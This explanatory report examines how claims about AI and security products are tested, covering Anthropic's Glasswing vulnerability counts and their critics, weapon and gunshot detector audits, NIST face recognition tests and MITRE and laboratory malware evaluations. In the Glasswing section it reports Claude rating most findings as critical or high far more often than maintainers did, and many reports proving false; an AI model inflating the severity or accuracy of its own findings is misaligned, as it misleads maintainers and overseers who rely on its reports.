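AI agents have found serious flaws in software that experts had examined for decades. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg that more than five million automated tests had missed. In *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, Ticong (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude found 493 issues in 25 projects. Some led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the flaws in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

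These successes leave little doubt that agents can find important, previously unknown flaws, but they don't show how many of an agent's reports are wrong. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight general-purpose models and found that they had high false-positive rates when examining source code. It concluded that models need a separate, repeatable check to confirm each finding.

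The largest public record of such findings comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude produced | 37,966 |
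| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been checking Anthropic's claims against Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings the company has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 findings had been sent to maintainers, 193 were waiting to be sent, and the remaining 2,073 entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

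Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts of fixes. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, but only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. About 400 of the findings that VulnCheck counted as reported but not fixed therefore have a patch. Anthropic's total could be slightly too high, because it includes any patch released after the report, even if the maintainer never replied.

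The fix rate also depends on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates, but maintainers never received most of those candidates. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to a copy of the dashboard's figures posted by Openwall (2026), a security project. The rate doubled in under six months, while the number of reports tripled. VulnCheck bases its complaint that fixes have stalled on the ledger, where the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 between early September and November.

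VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. The percentage covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious candidates, so the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the figure also counts real bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a finding can count as a true positive without telling a maintainer anything useful.

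Results at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much worse than 94.2% would suggest. According to Poireault, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed vulnerabilities of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. The result shows that a maintainer may have to reject several reports for each useful one, though one project can't establish the overall error rate, especially as maintainers differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Severity ratings can be inflated too. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

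VulnCheck's strongest argument against the project's importance is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a flaw that maintainers fix before attackers discover it would also count as unexploited. The ledger also leaves out some benefits because it excludes flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual.

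Anthropic hadn't responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. It already concedes part of the criticism on its dashboard, where it calls the count of true positives "only one proxy for impact" and the number of patches a more reliable but slower one. Anthropic says the backlog exists because human reviewers can't keep up with the number of candidates. It also says it lowered some totals in November after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another.

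The record therefore supports the claim that Claude has found thousands of real flaws, but not that it has found 37,966 vulnerabilities, that most of the reported ones are fixed, or that the process runs without people. Outside firms reproduce the flaws they review, and maintainers decide what to do about them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. This lets Anthropic report more flaws per reviewer but leaves the checking to maintainers.

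Cornelißen's own service, KIberschutz, also searches open-source software with AI, but it verifies each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, and maintainers can handle 120 reports much more easily than the larger project's 5,087.

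## What independent tests of weapon and gunshot detectors found

Testing a weapons scanner or gunshot detector requires someone to carry weapons through the scanner or fire a gun in a street, whereas researchers can test a security agent by replaying a recorded attack. Few independent testers have published results of such physical tests. Most of the evidence comes from customers' own trials and from audits of police records, which give some information about false alarms but little about how many real threats a product misses.

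### Scanners in the New York City subway

In the summer of 2024, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) tested Evolv's walk-through scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. Mayor Eric Adams had promoted the idea and predicted that "every turnstile" would one day be able to identify a person with a gun, CBS News reported. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police released the results that October in a four-sentence statement. In 2,749 scans, the scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

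The police gave the false alarm rate as 4.29%, which is the 118 false alarms divided by all the scans. If each of the 12 knives set off one alarm, the scanners raised 130 alarms and their precision was 9%. But the police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal or tools such as pocket knives, which riders may carry. If all 12 were legal, every alarm was false and the false alarm rate was 4.7%.

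The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the trial "objectively a failure". Finding no guns is weak evidence of failure. If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, even a perfect scanner would have a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The scanners may also have missed some guns. The published figures include no results from test weapons or from searches of riders the scanners cleared, so they don't give a detection rate. They also omit the sensitivity setting, so another buyer can't tell whether to expect the same false alarm rate.

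The trial provides more evidence about the work that the scanners create. At the trial's rate, screening a million riders would cause about 43,000 false alarms. The police didn't say how long each screening took, how many officers it required or how many riders refused. The scanners handled only about 91 people a day, by ArcaMax's calculation, so the trial couldn't show what would happen in a rush-hour crowd.

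The NYPD ran the trial and said afterwards that it had no contract with Evolv. The trial was independent of the seller but not disinterested, because the mayor had called the programme "very impressive" before anyone outside had seen the results. In October 2024 the city's Department of Investigation was looking into the trial.

Other public evidence doesn't establish how well such scanners detect weapons. A single miss, such as the knife used in a stabbing at a school in Utica, New York, shows only that the detection rate is below 100%. The FTC disputes the independence of a sports-security centre's report on Evolv. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 school systems in the state about their equipment. It warns that a person has to check every alert and that detection, particularly of smaller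 knives, depends on the sensitivity setting. School systems reported paying about $100,000 for each walk-through scanner with AI, compared with $17,500 for a simpler walk-through detector. The survey didn't measure whether the more expensive machines find more weapons.

### A Wi-Fi detector in a Pennsylvania school

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for hidden weapons. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb the radio waves, and software looks for patterns it associates with weapons. CurvePoint, a young Pittsburgh company, developed the system with a scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, December 2025) listed Hempfield among 15 school districts expected to take part in the pilot.

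By November 2026, the school had switched off the detector. The detector had raised many false alarms because it mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made the detector its main security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." Even 95% accuracy could have meant about 50 false alarms a day for every 1,000 pupils. Neither the school nor CurvePoint appears to have published the number of scans, the number of alarms or the setting.

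CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said that Hempfield was a test site "rather than an operational deployment" and that the company had no date for one. He attributed the reliability problems to conditions at the site. The trial is therefore evidence of how far the technology had come by 2026, not evidence that CurvePoint sold the school a finished product that failed. The district will get back the money it paid for the detectors, and it had kept its existing walk-through detectors.

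### Gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter's advertised accuracy of 97% and false positive rate of 0.5% depend on police departments to report errors. City auditors have instead checked what officers found when they responded to alerts, and have reported far lower accuracy.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers January 2020 to May 2021. The office is the watchdog for the city, which was paying ShotSpotter $33 million for three years of service. Police responded to 50,176 alerts, all of which ShotSpotter's reviewers had classed as probable gunshots. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%.

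The New York City Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, examined eight months of gunshot alerts from 2022 and 2023. The NYPD counted an alert as a confirmed shooting if it had evidence such as bullet casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. Officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of each month's alerts. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 as shootings. They found that 47 had another cause, such as firecrackers, and couldn't determine the cause of the other 771.

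The two sides disagree mainly about those 771 unconfirmed alerts. ShotSpotter's precision that month could be anywhere from 13%, if none of them were gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were. The company counts an unconfirmed alert as correct unless the police complain, while the 13% figure includes only confirmed alerts. But the 47 alerts that police traced to another cause alone make up 5% of the total, ten times the company's advertised false positive rate. The advertised rate is an average across many cities over a different period, so New York may have been worse than most.

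An unconfirmed alert can still come from real gunfire, since a shooter may leave before the police arrive and officers can overlook casings in the dark. The NYPD argues that later evidence may confirm some of these alerts, but it doesn't track how many. The Chicago report also cites a 2016 study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, which found that residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. This would help explain why so many alerts lack a witness. However, the study used ShotSpotter data to count gunfire, so any false alarms would also count as unreported shootings.

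Data from San Jose, California, suggest that a city can establish the cause of most alerts. The city tested a gunshot detector from another company, Flock Safety. Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* describes the results, which the city's Digital Privacy Office released. In the first four months, police confirmed half of the 123 alerts as gunfire and found that about a third were false. After Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, the confirmed share rose to 81%.

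| | Product | Confirmed | Found false | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | ShotSpotter | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| San Jose, first four months | Flock | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| San Jose, after recalibration | Flock | 81% | 7% | 12% |

With so few undetermined alerts, the range of possible precision is much narrower, between 81% and 93% after recalibration. This doesn't prove that Flock's detector is better than ShotSpotter's, because the two cities differ and may not confirm alerts in the same way. The percentages also don't count missed shootings, which recalibration may have increased while reducing false alarms.

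New York did have a performance target that covered missed shootings. Under its contract, ShotSpotter had to score at least 90% on this formula:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula resembles a detection rate, but it counts all alerts, including false ones. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed another five, for a score of 78%. Another 100 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 87%. If the formula had counted only confirmed shootings, and police had confirmed 20% of the alerts, the highest share in any month the auditors sampled, ShotSpotter would have caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%. The 20% comes from a different month and the whole city, so the 41% only illustrates how much the formula can overstate a detection rate. From January to June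 2023, ShotSpotter scored above 90% in all five boroughs, while police confirmed at most 13% of its alerts in any month.

SoundThinking rejects both audits. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the inspector general audited how the police used the tool, not how well it works, and that the data were incomplete. The inspector general's office agreed about the data, and PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes its complaint that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology. This is a fair objection to reading 9.1% as ShotSpotter's precision. But poor police records also weaken SoundThinking's 97% figure, because police who don't record what they found at a scene are unlikely to report every false alarm to the company.

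SoundThinking told Smart Cities Dive that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, cited a week in June 2024 with 24 shootings, 50% more than a year earlier, and urged officials to use every available tool. Clark is the company's chief executive. More shootings would make an accurate detector more valuable, but they aren't evidence that ShotSpotter is accurate.

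The NYPD's better argument is that alerts get officers to a scene sooner and locate it more precisely than 911 calls do. The auditors found some support for this. In June 2023, police reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. The 98-second difference could matter to someone who is bleeding, but it is about a third of the five minutes claimed in public data. In the same month, officers spent about 427 hours investigating alerts that they couldn't confirm or found to be false, which is about three and a half hours for each confirmed shooting. Both figures double if two officers responded.

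Audits like these can't establish how accurate the detectors are because nobody knows how many shots people fired. A city could measure accuracy by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places, then counting the alerts.

### Cameras that look for guns

The most detailed independent figures on software that checks camera footage for visible guns come from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. In 2025 it examined the use of one such system, Omnilert, in Baltimore County's schools after a false alarm over a pupil with a crisp packet. The county has a three-year, $2.6 million contract, and the software scans footage from 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner.

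The inspector general looked at two years of alerts, up to November 2025. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, the schools would have received 400 alerts for every 10,000 flagged objects and called the police about fewer than four.

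Four pupils who are suing Omnilert and the county say these findings mean that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that this goes too far because some alerts were for replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica gun may not require the police, but most schools would want to know about it. Low precision is also to be expected when real guns are so rare. The schools received thousands of alerts in two years, a heavy load for the staff who read them, though each of the 9,500 cameras produced few.

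None of these figures measures how many guns the cameras missed. In a separate lawsuit, a pupil injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software was running but didn't detect the handgun before the shots. No court has ruled on this claim. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's AI detection system identified six real firearms. This is good evidence that such systems can work, but the count excludes any guns the system missed.

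No independent measurement of a camera-based gun detector's detection rate appears to be public. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, has complained that ZeroEyes and Evolv leave policymakers without complete information about misses and false alarms. However, the Department of Homeland Security upgraded ZeroEyes' designation under the SAFETY Act from developmental to full. According to Security Informed's *ZeroEyes Achieves Full SAFETY Act Designation*, the company had to demonstrate thorough testing and a history of successful use. Officials may therefore have seen good evidence, but the designation doesn't give schools any error rates to compare.

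### How public tests of face recognition work

Buyers of face recognition software can make such comparisons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tests this software continuously and publishes the results. Developers from any country can take part free of charge. They send NIST a compiled program, without the source code, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that include visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. Because NIST keeps these photographs secret, developers can't train their software on them.

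Face recognition software scores how alike two faces are and declares a match above a threshold, which works like a weapon detector's sensitivity setting. To test whether programs can tell when two photographs show the same person, NIST sets each program's threshold to allow the same rate of false matches, such as one in a million comparisons of different people. It then publishes how often each program fails to match two photographs of the same person, so sellers can't combine error rates from different settings.

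NIST publishes the results under each developer's name, including the poor ones. In 2019 it published a study comparing the error rates of 189 programs by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Anyone can check a sales claim against these results, as the FTC did with the face recognition company IntelliVision.

A developer may send NIST a different version from the one it sells, and a shop's security camera may produce worse pictures than those taken at a visa office. NIST also doesn't test the people who act on a match. But buyers can compare how competing programs did on the same photographs, and no public test allows that comparison for weapon or gunshot detectors.

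Part of the reason is that US agencies use face recognition at borders and in criminal investigations, so the government has a strong interest in testing it and millions of photographs to test it with. A laboratory can also run hundreds of face recognition programs on the same files, while a gunshot detector's performance depends on where its sensors are and how sound travels between nearby buildings.

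Camera-based gun detection would be the easiest of these products to test in NIST's way, because it is also software that analyses images. A laboratory could film actors with guns, phones and umbrellas, keep the footage secret and run every seller's software on it. It would have to report results with and without human reviewers, since sellers such as ZeroEyes include human review in the service. Testing a walk-through scanner requires the machine itself, which sellers can withhold. According to the ACLU, Evolv refused to let IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, buy one.

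## How AI cybersecurity tools are tested, and what the tests leave out

Cybersecurity software is easier to test than weapon scanners, and outsiders test it far more often. MITRE re-enacts the methods of real attackers, and commercial laboratories test products against recent malware. But sellers usually decide whether to take part, and they choose which results to advertise.

### A MITRE evaluation step by step

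Since 2019, MITRE has run the ATT&CK Evaluations, which are named after its public catalogue of attackers' methods. The main series tests endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on a company's computers, raise alerts and can block an attack.

MITRE first picks one or more real attackers and plans an attack based on their known methods. It tells sellers in advance what kind of attacker to expect. For 2025 it described a criminal group that tricks employees and abuses cloud accounts, and a Chinese-aligned espionage group with its own malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Because sellers get this notice, Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) compares the evaluations to an open-book exam.

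Sellers then set up their products in MITRE's test network. They can combine several products, so the results may not apply to a buyer who plans to purchase only one. Trend Micro used its endpoint, network and cloud security modules together in 2025, according to *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers.

In the detection tests, which come first, sellers turn off blocking so that the attack can run to the end. MITRE and the seller collect the evidence together, and MITRE rates how well the product detected each small action, or sub-step. The 2025 round had 90 sub-steps, 62 in the criminal attack and 28 in the espionage attack. AhnLab's *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7* describes one in which the mock attacker created a cloud account with a name that followed the victim company's usual pattern.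 An alert that only marks the new account as suspicious counts as a "general" detection. A "tactic" detection also explains the attacker's purpose, in this case to avoid notice, and a "technique" detection adds the method, disguising the account as a legitimate one.

Sellers then get a day to change their settings and repeat the test, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, which describes the 2024 round. They can add rules that detect what their product missed. ESET, a Slovak security company that took part in 2025, says the second run is meant to reflect how security teams constantly adjust their products. That is a fair reason to include it, but a company can't repeat a real attack that its product missed.

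In the protection tests, sellers turn blocking back on, and a product passes only if it stops the attack before serious harm occurs. MITRE planned seven of these tests in 2025 but dropped one because the attacker's changes were too hard to tell from an administrator's normal work. Another contained only harmless activity, so a claim of "100% protection" is based on five attacks, too few to rule out a high miss rate.

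MITRE publishes every participant's results but doesn't score or rank them, and sellers calculate their own scores instead. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* calls the process "a collaborative experience" and says readers won't find scores or ratings.

### How several sellers can win the same round

The latest published round, from December 2025, had 11 participants. CrowdStrike, Cybereason, Cynet (2025), Sophos, AhnLab and ESET each announced at least one perfect result.

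| Seller | Headline result | What else a buyer should know |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 100% detection, 100% protection, no false positives | Its detection chart shows results after all runs |
| Cybereason | 100% detection without configuration changes, no false positives | It blocked harmless activity, according to Forrester |
| Cynet | 100% protection and detection visibility, no false positives | It blocked harmless activity, according to Forrester |
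| Sophos | 100% detection | The figure comes from the run after configuration changes |
| AhnLab | 100% protection | It was about 90% accurate on harmless sub-steps |
| ESET | 100% protection | It detected 66.67% of the attack activity |

The sellers used different measures and different runs. Cybereason compared itself with its rivals using only results from before any configuration changes, while CrowdStrike's chart also included runs from after the changes. Sophos reached 100% by counting every kind of detection, but its product identified the technique in only 86 of the 90 sub-steps. Sellers did the same in earlier rounds. Techzine reports that in 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% too, because they counted attack steps that their products had recorded without raising an alert.

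The claims about false alarms are harder to reconcile. Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something in the protection test that contained only harmless activity. By ESET's count, nine sellers entered the protection tests, so a third raised false alarms there. Cybereason may have based its claim of "zero false positives" on the detection tests, which also included harmless sub-steps, but it doesn't say so in its announcement and elsewhere in it describes its false positives as "minimal". AhnLab blocked nothing harmless in the protection tests, but its 90% accuracy in the detection tests means it raised a false alarm on about one in ten harmless sub-steps.

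Products also differed in how much work they gave analysts. According to Forrester, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of alerts for each attack because they grouped related events, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Trend Micro says it had already cut its alerts significantly since 2024. Some of the alerts were low priority, and a customer might never see them.

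Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, warned after the 2024 round that a seller claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) repeated the warning when the new results came out. CrowdStrike's product did well on this test, and overly sensitive settings don't easily explain its result, since they would normally cause many alerts.

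ESET makes the opposite argument about its own 66.67%. It says it deliberately doesn't try to detect every action because analysts need a few clear alerts, not a label for each thing an attacker does. ESET has an obvious interest in saying this, but its product did stop all the attacks in the protection tests. An analyst who gets a clear alert about a stolen password may not need another when the thief lists the files in a folder. A count of detected sub-steps also doesn't show whether a product recognises that separate events belong to one attack. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) reconstructed several of MITRE's attack scenarios to examine whether products can make these connections, which MITRE's categories don't capture.

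The 90 sub-steps come from only two attacks, so their number can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A product that recognises the start of an attack may detect the rest much more easily. Detecting all 90 sub-steps therefore doesn't rule out miss rates above about 3%, as detecting 90 independent attacks would by the rule of three.

A good result also doesn't show that AI produced it. Cybereason credits an "AI-driven correlation engine", and CrowdStrike calls its platform "AI-native", but MITRE tests the whole product. In two protection tests that AhnLab describes in detail, its software blocked the attacker's files because they matched signatures, which are stored patterns from known malicious files. Antivirus programs used signatures long before sellers advertised AI. Whether AI stopped the attack matters to a buyer who is paying extra for it, but not to one who only wants the attack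 stopped.

### Why three large sellers left

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and new products, SentinelOne (2025) said it was prioritising product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the test takes a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made it too hard that year and that it had let its annual forum with sellers lapse. A product manager at the software company ManageEngine cited the new cloud attacks and MITRE's 2024 decision to start recording how many alerts each product raised as other difficulties.

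Critics thought MITRE's tests had become advertising. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which continued to take part, called them "vendor theater" and said that sellers were spending heavily "for PR wins, not real security improvements". Techzine reports that in 2024 some sellers had chosen settings that suited MITRE's criteria but would have flooded a real security team with alerts. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said after the 2024 round that some products had higher false positive rates than detection rates.

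None of this shows that the three companies expected to do badly. Palo Alto Networks says its product detected every technique in the previous two rounds without configuration changes, and Microsoft was still advertising its result in December 2024. But their absence makes the results less useful, because a buyer can't compare their products with the 11 that took part. About 30 sellers participated in 2023 and 19 in 2024.

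The departures may also have raised the average score. Techzine reports that about two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack activity in 2024, and that the average was almost 100% in 2025, after the weaker participants had left. The products may have improved too, but the tests differ too much from year to year for the averages to show by how much.

MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 and has said it would revive the forum. Some sellers are also trying another test, including Palo Alto Networks, which left MITRE's. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs. SE Labs' testers have been imitating state-backed and criminal groups since July 2026, and the laboratory plans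 to publish the results in January 2027. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will be able to examine the evidence before publication.

### How the commercial laboratories work

The best-known commercial laboratories are AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and SE Labs in London. They test many products at once and repeat the tests regularly.

AV-Comparatives opens newly found malicious web links on computers protected by each product. The products can use their updates and cloud services, as they would at a customer's office. It also runs recent malicious files from a separate collection. AV-TEST combines new attacks from websites and emails with a much larger set of malware that has circulated in recent weeks. Both laboratories choose the samples themselves, so a seller can't submit only malware that its product catches. But sellers are most likely to have already seen malware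 that spreads widely, and a collection of it will contain few attacks written for a single victim.

SE Labs puts more weight on complete attacks. Its testers act as intruders and record whether a product stopped them at the first email, after they had gained more access, or not at all. According to Poireault, PIVOT will distinguish products that interrupted an attack early from those that detected it but let the attacker continue. Testing with complete attacks resembles a targeted attack more closely than opening a malicious file does, but it takes more labour, so testers can try fewer attacks.

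All three laboratories check for false alarms by running harmless software. AV-Comparatives approves a business product only if it blocks at least 90% of threats and raises no false alarms on common business programs. AV-TEST includes false alarms in a usability score. SE Labs penalises a product more for blocking a popular program than an obscure one, since more customers would notice.

Testing laboratories get much of their income from sellers, who pay for private tests, advice on improving their products and the right to use award logos in advertising. A laboratory that fails too many products could lose customers, but its awards would become worthless if every product won one. Sellers' fees also fund tests that few buyers could afford.

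A seller that commissions a private test can usually keep a bad result to itself. Some public tests offer similar protection. For example, AV-Comparatives has let sellers remain anonymous in reports on its endpoint prevention and response test. Withholding results can mislead buyers even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a product catches 95% of attacks, and its seller commissions four tests with 100 attacks each. There is about a 40% chance that the product will catch 98% or more in at least one test, and the seller can publish that result and withhold the others.

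### Why scores near 100% tell buyers little

In September 2026, AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) announced that 11 of 14 products had passed that year's endpoint prevention and response test, which simulates targeted attacks. Buyers can see which products met the laboratory's standard, but not which of the 11 is best. Scores in the routine malware tests are even closer. AV-TEST gives up to 18 points for protection, speed and usability, and most products in recent rounds have earned at least 17.5. In AV-Comparatives' recent tests of web attacks, most products have blocked at least 98% of the attacks.

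Differences between products' detection rates are often due to chance. If two products face 400 attacks and one misses two while the other misses four, their detection rates are 99.5% and 99%. But the first product's true miss rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.8%, and the second's from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so the test can't show which is better. Buyers can learn more by combining several rounds of testing, since a product that scores slightly lower every time is probably worse.

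A product with a perfect false alarm score can still raise false alarms in use. By the rule of three, a product that raises none on 1,000 harmless files could still raise about 60 a year at a company whose staff open 20,000 new files a year. The risk is greater for companies that write their own software, because no testing laboratory has those programs in its collection.

High scores partly reflect real progress. A product that blocks 99% of new malicious links protects its users from most of the threats they will meet on the web. The score is much weaker evidence of protection against attackers who adapt to the product, or who log in with a stolen password and need no malware.

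### Licence terms and the disputes of 2017

Many business software licences let customers test a product for their own use but forbid them from publishing the results without the seller's permission, so each buyer has to repeat the work. Database researchers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose comparison of databases in the early 1980s displeased the software company Oracle.

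New York's attorney general challenged such a restriction in a suit against Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software. The company's terms barred customers from publishing reviews or test results without its consent. In 2003 a state court found the language deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it. The ruling depended on the restriction's wording, so it didn't settle whether other sellers could enforce theirs.

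Cylance, an American company that used machine learning to detect malware, became the subject of a dispute over tests that sellers design themselves. The news site Ars Technica reported in April 2017 that Cylance had given a potential customer 48 files to compare its product with competitors'. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while the others missed some. An engineer at the customer examined the files and found that seven weren't malware. In this test, a product that correctly ignored those seven would have looked worse than one that flagged them.

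Cylance denied rigging the comparison and said it altered known malware to create files that no product had seen, as real attackers do. This is a reasonable way to test detection of new threats, but the tester has to check that each altered file is still harmful. Cylance also objected to laboratories testing its product without permission. The dispute ended without a court ruling on whose tests were fair. BlackBerry bought Cylance in 2019 and later entered the product in a MITRE evaluation.

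In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal judge to stop NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, from publishing a comparison that included its Falcon product. CrowdStrike said NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly, broken the licence terms and run an incomplete test. The judge refused, and NSS Labs released the report with a "caution" rating for Falcon.

Sellers have good reason to worry about bad tests. Modern security products often judge a program by what it does when it runs, so a test that only scans stored files leaves out one of their main abilities. A tester may also switch off a feature by mistake or use malware that no longer works. Even in MITRE's 2024 tests, according to Techzine, a product that missed one step could also lose credit for a later step that depended on it.

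The NSS Labs case supports this complaint. The two companies settled in May 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew its results for Falcon. By then, buyers had been able to read the rating for more than two years. NSS Labs said the results were inaccurate and it hadn't properly configured the product with its prevention features turned on. This statement was part of a confidential settlement, so it is weaker evidence than an independent retest would have been.

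A laboratory needs the seller's help to configure a product for a fair test, but a seller that can veto publication can suppress accurate results that make its product look bad. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include sellers and laboratories, adopted a standard in 2018 to address this problem. A laboratory that follows the standard publishes its test plan in advance, notifies the sellers whose products it will test, and discloses how it funds the test. Sellers can comment on the plan and dispute the results. AMTSO then checks whether the laboratory followed the procedure.

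The standard covers how a laboratory conducts a test, not how hard the test is. It sets no minimum number of attacks and no pass mark, so a laboratory could comply and still use malware that nearly every product catches. Compliance mainly assures buyers that sellers had a chance to correct mistakes and that the laboratory didn't change the rules during the test.

NSS Labs opposed the standard and in September 2018 sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that sellers had conspired to boycott laboratories that didn't follow it. AMTSO denied this. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike, then dropped the rest of the case in late 2019, so no court decided whether a boycott had taken place. NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

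### Matching the test to the claim

Malware and intrusion tests don't measure how well AI agents close alerts or find software flaws, which need the separate tests described earlier. Independent evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have generally found that guardrails perform worse than their makers report.

| Kind of test | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE detection test | The product detected these actions by these attackers, in a stated run | A detection rate for attacks in general |
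| MITRE protection test | The product stopped a few specific attacks | "We stop breaches", or a false alarm rate for a real network |
| Laboratory malware test | The product blocked a given share of recent, common threats | Protection against attackers who adapt, or a ranking of products with nearly equal scores |
| Laboratory test of complete attacks | The product interrupted these attacks at a known stage | A precise miss rate, because the attacks are few |
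| Private test paid for by the seller | The product achieved this result at least once | Typical performance, unless the seller publishes all its tests |
| Comparison using the seller's samples | The product flags these files | Superiority over competitors |
| Buyer's own trial | The number of alerts and false alarms on that buyer's network | A detection rate, unless the buyer also stages attacks |

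## How inflated claims affect what organisations buy and how they use it

A school that installs a weapons scanner learns within days how often the scanner mistakes laptops for weapons, but it may never learn how many weapons the scanner misses. Buyers can measure the false alarm rate themselves, but they mostly have to rely on the seller for the detection rate.

### Why buyers can't easily judge quality

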